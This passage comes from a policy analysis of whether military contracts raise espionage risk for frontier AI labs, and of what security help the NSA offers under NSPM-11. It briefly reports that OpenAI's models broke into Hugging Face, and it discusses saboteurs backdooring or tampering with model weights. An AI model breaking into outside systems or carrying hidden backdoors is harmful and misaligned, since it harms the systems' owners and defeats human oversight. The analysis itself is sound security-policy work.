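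If they did, a lab could end up with cleared employees and a standing relationship with a spy agency without selling the military anything. This would make the exposure claim harder to test. If a study found that foreign agents approached labs with cleared cryptographers more often than other labs, the clearances might have attracted them, but the models' skill at breaking codes would also be reason enough, and the labs would have needed the clearances only because of that skill.

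A lab that refuses to sell to a combatant command may still be unable to avoid the NSA's attention if it builds a sufficiently capable model. That would limit what a lab could achieve by refusing defense contracts. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

### A model that nobody needs to steal

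Llama's weights were free to download both before and after Meta opened the model to American defense agencies, so a spy had no reason to break into Meta to steal them. If attacks on Meta's AI work had risen sharply after the defense work began, the military connection would have been a more plausible cause than it is for OpenAI.

No such rise is visible. Meta was not among the September advisory's reported targets, and China's sanctions apparently did not include it. Iran's threat of 31 March also named companies with no obvious military work.

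Meta's case weakly supports the capability explanation. Publishing the weights removed one motive for attacking the company, and its defense work did not visibly create another. But a new motive could easily have gone unnoticed, because the spies most interested in soldiers' use of Llama would try hardest to stay hidden.

Foreign groups interested in the military use of Llama might target a company other than Meta, such as Scale AI, which built Defense Llama. When an agency runs Llama in its own data center, Meta doesn't necessarily learn what the agency's staff ask the model. Foreign interest in the military use of Llama could have grown considerably without leading to more attacks on Meta.

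Even when a model's weights are open, military use makes it a more attractive target for sabotage, just as it does a closed model. A saboteur who corrupted a Llama model before Meta published it could affect military users along with everyone else. A saboteur could also post an altered copy online and hope that a careless contractor installed it.

Meta also has other things to steal, such as the training methods that the Mercor breach may have exposed. The comparison doesn't apply to any model whose weights Meta keeps private, because those weights are an ordinary target for theft. Foreign spies also had reasons to break into Meta long before Llama existed, since the company holds the private messages and contacts of a large part of the world's population. An intrusion into its network could therefore have nothing to do with AI.

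### How many cases a measurement would need

All of this evidence concerns the direction of the effect. The public counts of attacks are far too small to estimate its size.

Suppose the public eventually learns of one serious attempt in ten. A lab without a defense agreement faces an average of ten attempts a year, and a similar lab with an agreement faces fifteen. The public would hear of an average of one attempt a year against the first lab and one and a half against the second. If attempts are independent, the chance of hearing of exactly one in a given year is about 37 percent for the first lab and 33 percent for the second. Someone who heard of exactly one attempt that year would learn almost nothing about which kind of lab it was, even though the agreement had raised the average number of attempts by half.

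A researcher would need about 190 publicly known attempts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. At these rates, that means watching about 78 labs of each kind for a year, or five of each kind for more than 15 years. There aren't nearly that many frontier labs, and their models would not stay equally good for 15 years.

A smaller effect would be harder to find. A very large one, such as a tenfold rise in attempts, might have shown up by now, but only if the extra attackers were no better at hiding than the rest. Spies who want military information are probably better at hiding than companies that run thousands of fraudulent customer accounts.

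Fuller reporting would help more than waiting for new cases. If labs detected and reported every serious attempt, the same test would need only about eight years of records from each kind of lab, which four labs of each kind could supply in two years. The labs would still have to be alike in other ways. Anthropic and OpenAI are the best pair so far, but both work with the NSA.

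## What protection the government provides and what it has achieved

The NSA wants to use the AI labs' models, and it must also help protect them under NSPM-11, President Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in the national security agencies. The offset claim depends on whether this protection works and whether a defense agreement gets a lab more of it.

### Who can get help under NSPM-11

In section 4(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the heads of the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the intelligence community and the NSA to "develop partnerships with willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships should help secure the country's most advanced AI, and distillation is the only threat the section names. A company has to be willing, but the section doesn't require a defense contract, a clearance or good relations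 with the Pentagon, so on paper Anthropic qualifies as easily as OpenAI.

The wording leaves the agencies a lot of freedom. They "shall" form partnerships, but each kind of help is optional (a partnership "may" include it), so an agency could arguably comply by sending a few companies an occasional warning. The memorandum gives companies no enforceable rights, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The White House's *Fact Sheet* fairly describes the partnerships as an offer to companies.

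A defense agreement can still make the government's help easier to get. Officials can't normally share classified intelligence with people who lack clearances, and a lab that does classified work already has employees who can receive the full warning. Another lab might get only an unclassified version without the most useful details, though clearing a few of its staff would probably solve most of this problem.

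Officials may also treat protection as a bargaining tool. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* is a pair of essays by Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer. Nguyen writes that Washington can't build frontier models itself, so it offers the companies contracts together with security research and threat intelligence, and threatens to end the contracts if they misbehave. If officials think of contracts and protection as one package, they may offer a lab that refuses military work less protection than section 4(c) allows.

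### What each kind of help could stop

The memorandum lists six kinds of help, which address different routes of attack.

| Help | Route it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Attacks that American agencies have already spotted | Attacks nobody has spotted |
| Joint red-team exercises | Weaknesses that testers can find and the lab can fix | Weaknesses the testers miss |
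| Personnel vetting | Planted job candidates and staff with hidden foreign ties | Employees who turn after they are hired |
| Data center security | Break-ins, tampered equipment and theft from training clusters | Office email, suppliers and researchers' memories |
| Joint security research | Theft by the best state teams | Everything, until the research produces something usable |
| Technical support like that for defense suppliers | Deceptive links, unpatched software and other common methods | New zero-days, insiders and distillation |

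Threat intelligence is the government help a private company would find hardest to replace. The Washington Times (2024) reported an example that an NSA official gave that September. The agency knew that hackers were targeting a capability of one of its partner companies. It bought one of the devices involved for its experts to examine, and worked with four companies to reduce the threat. The NSA presumably learned of the plan by watching the hackers, which a company's security team usually can't do. The official didn't say how the attack would have ended without the NSA's help.

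Government intelligence probably helps less against distillation, because the labs can see the suspicious accounts themselves. Anthropic traced distillation of its models to particular researchers without any publicly known government help. An agency could still tell several labs that the same reseller was behind accounts on all their services.

"Red-team" can mean that testers check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as hack a power company, or that they attack the developer to see whether they can steal the model. Only the second directly tests a lab's defenses, and NSPM-11 doesn't specify which it means. VandeHei writes that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team top models, which is the first kind. Private testers can also attack a lab to test its defenses, as the researchers who reached OpenAI's code with Claude's help showed. The NSA's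 advantage would be that it knows how Chinese and Russian hackers work.

Vetting against government records could help a lab catch someone applying under a stolen identity, like the North Koreans who took American technology jobs. It would probably have missed Linwei Ding, who got involved with a Chinese company while he was already at Google. If half of the insiders who steal from labs took the job in order to steal, screening that caught 80 percent of that half, but nobody who decided to steal later, would cut insider theft by 40 percent.

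Limiting what employees can access would work against both groups, and a lab can do that without the government. After an alleged attempt to make recordings at OpenAI, researchers called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information, according to *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). Vetting hurts labs if it drives away foreign researchers, whom they badly want. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that labs can keep hiring them if the checks depend on the risk involved.

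Data center security matters most for the newest model weights because labs train and store them there. Better guards, inspected hardware and government help detecting intruders could protect a model before anyone outside the company has used it. But the memorandum refers to "our Nation's data centers", which seems to exclude sites such as the OpenAI campus in Abu Dhabi, where the physical danger is greatest.

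The item on joint research covers security work that companies "cannot undertake alone". One possible project is better protection for weights while a model is running, when the computer has to use them and can't keep them locked away. CSIS also expects the labs' partnerships with the national laboratories to make intellectual property harder to steal.

A defense contract has mattered most for the last item. The NSA gives Pentagon suppliers free services, such as scans for weaknesses visible from the internet and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious websites. A company ordinarily qualifies by having a Pentagon contract or access to the Pentagon's nonpublic information. Under section 4(c), agencies can offer "similar" support to a lab with neither. These services may help a small drone maker a lot, but a frontier lab probably already pays for equivalents and so gains less.

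### What the NSA's center has delivered

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had just completed a study identifying theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge. Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, said the center would help industry understand threats to its intellectual property, according to Breaking Defense. The agency planned to help protect AI companies more than a year before Meta and Anthropic announced the first of the new defense agreements.

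A year later, Kristina Walter, who ran the larger NSA center that houses the AI center, told The Washington Times that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies" and would share what it knew about states that target AI. She wouldn't name the companies, but said the choice depended on who would have the biggest impact on national security. That criterion favors the companies with the best models, whether or not they sell to the armed forces. But Google and Microsoft already shared the Pentagon's cloud contract, so some of her partners may also have been military suppliers.

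Walter rejected the idea that working with the NSA makes a company a target. "Those companies are being targeted whether they're working with us or not," she said. She was in a better position to know than almost anyone outside government, but she was also recruiting partners, so she had an interest in reassuring them. Her claim covers security partnerships, which put much less military information inside a company than a contract to run models for a combatant command. She also said the companies are attacked partly because they are "critical to the warfighter". If she is right, supplying the military helps attract attackers.

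The center has since changed its name to the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes its purpose as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base. The page also sets a wider goal of defending the nation's AI, but a lab's commercial research doesn't fit the narrower purpose well. The center also has a lot of other work. In June 2026 The Decoder reported that it would supply most of the technical expertise for an effort to put commercial models safely on the government's most highly classified networks. That work helps the government as a customer, but it protects the lab only to the extent that a thief might otherwise have stolen the model's weights from those networks.

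Most of the government protection that the public can inspect is written advice. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents do things their users didn't intend, such as moving data out of a system or breaking into another one. Some of this guidance should also help against spies, because a lab that notices when its own agent copies files to an outside computer is more likely to notice when a person does.

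### The October deadline

The 120-day deadline in section 4(c) passed on 3 October 2026. Public statements reveal little about which companies had joined a partnership by then or what help they were getting. On 27 August Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said the agency was having many conversations with frontier companies but didn't name them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. The clearest public result before the deadline was the September advisory on distillation.

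The agencies could have signed several partnerships in secret, and they would have decent reasons to. For example, foreign spies could use a public list of the labs that the NSA helps to work out which labs it doesn't help.

Outside experts still described the government's help as incomplete. *After Mythos*, a set of recommendations from the think tank IAPS, urged the NSA's center to extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights. This suggests that the coverage promised in 2024 was at best partial. At the end of November, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) still argued that Washington must stop treating the labs' security as "a private business decision". A week later, VandeHei wrote that the labs secure and police themselves.

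According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, the NSA also planned to start forming five mission centers in October, including new ones for AI, China and cyber operations. An AI center might give the labs a better partner in the long run, but the reorganization was due to begin in the same month as a deadline and was unlikely to speed anything up.

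Another program could bring faster warnings. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, adopted its charter on 15 October and has until 12 February 2027 to work out how the government should handle the most advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build a system for labs to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force's leaders demanded prompt notification from all frontier AI companies, with no exception for those that don't work for the Pentagon. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a lab that didn't notify the government.

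### The duties that come with classified work

Classified work also obliges a lab to protect itself. These duties could protect it more than voluntary help does, because a company can't ignore them when it gets busy. The three main duties each cover only part of the company.

A company with a facility clearance has to appoint a security officer, get clearances for its senior leaders, run a program to detect insider threats and report suspicious contacts to DCSA, which also inspects the company. The insider-threat program focuses on employees with clearances, so it may not cover a researcher who knows how the next model works but never touches classified material.

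In a foreign-ownership review, officials check whether a foreign investor could influence the company in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. If the risk is serious, they can require safeguards, such as a board of cleared American citizens that the foreign owner can't direct. This prevents investors from using ownership to gain covert access to the company's classified work. It doesn't necessarily stop them from learning about unclassified research, which may be more valuable than the classified work at an AI lab.

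In November 2025, the Pentagon began adding a cybersecurity certification requirement to new contracts. At the middle of the certification's three levels, a company has to meet 110 security requirements, which cover passwords, encryption, logs of who used a system and similar controls. They apply to systems that handle the Pentagon's sensitive but unclassified information and to any that protect those systems. Many contractors keep this information on a small separate network so that the rest of the company doesn't have to qualify. Most procurement regulations don't automatically apply to prototype agreements like the one OpenAI signed in June 2025, so a lab with such an agreement may need certification only if the Pentagon negotiated for it.

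None of the three normally reaches the training clusters and research networks where the newest weights are, unless a lab brings government data to those machines. Anthropic planned prototypes tuned on Pentagon data. If it had tuned them on its own cluster with sensitive files, the cluster would have had to meet the Pentagon's rules for that data. A lab that does the tuning inside a government system avoids that burden, but its commercial cluster doesn't get the extra security.

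The baseline AI security practices that NSPM-11 orders in section 5(e) are for the "national security enterprise", which the memorandum defines as the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other government agencies with a national security role. They don't cover a developer's unreleased frontier model, although the memorandum says their purpose is to protect "America's most critical AI systems". Another 2026 White House memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12*, likewise sets policy for national security systems.

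OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require frontier developers, and the companies that host and run models, to secure the systems they control. Such a law would protect the weights of every lab, including those that refuse defense work. It would also weaken the offset claim, because good security would no longer be a benefit of having a contract. OpenAI wrote the proposal after its own models had broken into Hugging Face, so it also had a reputation to repair.

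### Results among older suppliers

Officials have helped and regulated defense suppliers for much longer, but they have published surprisingly little about whether it works. By September 2024 the NSA's collaboration center had enrolled more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies, but the NSA hasn't published a comparison of breaches at those companies and at similar ones that didn't join. Even a lower breach rate might not be due to the program, because the companies that sign up are probably more careful to begin with.

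The case of the targeted device is almost the only public evidence of the government stopping an intrusion. Security agencies have good reason to keep their successes secret, since a hacker who learns how the NSA caught one operation will run the next one differently. Outsiders can reasonably believe there are more cases, but they can't work out from this one how many there are or what share of attacks they represent.

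Failures are easier to find than successes. Officials documented more than 800 security violations at cleared contractors in fiscal year 2025, or roughly one for every 16 facilities. A violation can be as minor as a safe left open overnight, and inspectors who look harder find more of them, so the figure doesn't show that clearances are useless.

The Russian hackers who broke into contractors' networks also exploited ordinary weaknesses that the Pentagon's rules and the NSA's free services are meant to remove. The government eventually discovered the breaches and gave everyone else a useful warning, but only after the hackers had taken the emails.

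This record suggests that government help makes common attacks harder and sometimes catches a sophisticated one. It does not support any specific estimate of how much attackers' success rate falls, such as the cut of about a third that would offset a 50% rise in attempts.

### The level no company can reach alone

In 2024 RAND judged that AI developers would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach the highest of its five security levels. Some of the necessary technology didn't exist, and without access to intelligence, a company can't easily learn how the best foreign spy agencies operate.

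The government's plans have moved closer to RAND's advice since then. The joint research in section 4(c) is for the kind of work that RAND thought companies couldn't do alone. In section 4(b), Trump also ordered a plan for advanced computing facilities with high security requirements. A lab could in principle keep its most dangerous model in one, but the facilities are for the government's own use and Congress still has to fund them.

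Labs have hired their own people who understand espionage. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, according to Constantin. A lab can hire former intelligence officers without a defense contract, and they can teach its staff to recognize a spy's attempt to recruit them. But they can't provide current intelligence about who is planning an attack.

There is less sign of progress in securing data centers. IAPS recommends a small pilot project in secure inference (running a model while protecting it from theft) to find out whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. If the next step is a small pilot, the labs are probably well short of the top security level. OpenAI and Anthropic are still around the third level, so for the next year or so a lab may gain more by spending on its own security than by waiting for help from the NSA.

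### Access to all the models

The agencies that protect the labs also want to use their models. "We want access to all the models," Kosiba said in August. Defense One points out that access could mean several arrangements, which carry very different risks. The NSA never holds the weights if it uses a model through the company's own service, but installing the model inside a government system creates another copy of the weights to guard.

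An executive order from June asks developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order forbids officials to turn it into a licensing system. The order doesn't cover models whose weights the developer publishes. The case for early access is strong because it lets the NSA find out what a new model could do to American networks while there is still time to fix them.

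But early access brings more people, including the trusted partners, into contact with an unreleased model, which is what a foreign rival would most like to steal. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that no public criteria exist for choosing the trusted partners, so outsiders can't judge how well they would protect what they see. It also objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for the program and decides which models meet it. A lab could come to depend on one agency as its examiner, customer and source of security advice, and would then find it hard to complain if the agency handled a model carelessly.

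The NSA has lost secrets of its own. In 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools taken from the agency. The next year, North Korean hackers used one in WannaCry, an attack that disabled computers in hospitals and businesses around the world. A stolen frontier model could be harder to counter than a stolen hacking tool, because a software update can fix the flaw that a tool exploits.

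How the NSA uses a model can give foreign governments more reason to target its developer. Defense One, citing The New York Times, reports that the NSA has used Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks and to evaluate how well it finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Those four countries now have a reason to seek access to Mythos, either to learn which weaknesses it can find or to damage it. The model's hacking ability alone would have made Anthropic a target, but a country probably cares more once it knows that the NSA has tested the model on that country's networks.

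### The ban on switching systems off

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on. The military argument is that a commander who plans an operation around a model can't have its maker turn it off halfway through over a disagreement about policy.

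The rule also has a security benefit. If a lab can't remotely shut down the military's copy, a hacker who takes over the lab's systems can't either. Requiring approval for changes gives inspectors a chance to catch a tampered update, though perhaps not a well-hidden backdoor.

The drawback is delay when a lab needs to act quickly. If a developer discovered that someone had corrupted a model that a command was using, it would have to get approval before replacing or disabling the model, which would give the saboteur more time. The same problem could affect the lab's ordinary business if soldiers depend on a service that the lab runs for everyone, because taking a service offline is a common way to stop an intruder. A sensible contract would have an emergency procedure for this. NSPM-11 leaves such details to "contractual clauses or other means", and the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects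 the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements that AI companies should watch closely.

### Protection that officials can withdraw

Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors such as Anthropic, which worked through Palantir. The government has a reasonable case here too, because an army shouldn't base its plans on a supplier that keeps refusing to do what the army needs, and a written rule gives suppliers more notice than a sudden order.

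Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official and Nguyen's co-author, asks how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company. He and Nguyen both think the provision stems from the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Horowitz also doubts that people will trust this White House to keep the memorandum's promises about responsible use. A lab might similarly doubt that the White House will keep the memorandum's promises of protection.

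Ending a contract could also cut off security help that came through it. The memorandum seems to allow for this, because agencies can grant waivers of up to a year, and "threat intelligence sharing" is one of the permitted reasons. A waiver would give a lab in a dispute some help, but an agency decides whether to grant it, and a year is a short time to build defenses against a foreign state.

A lab has more bargaining power when agencies badly want its model. Two weeks before the memorandum, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic and the government were finalizing a classified contract to keep the NSA's access to Anthropic's products, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. The contract left out the "any lawful use" language and barred use of the model on Americans' data. Officials said the White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies.

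A lab with weaker models couldn't count on such terms. If it let its own security team shrink because the NSA was watching its networks, it would be in serious trouble when officials ended the contract and refused a waiver.
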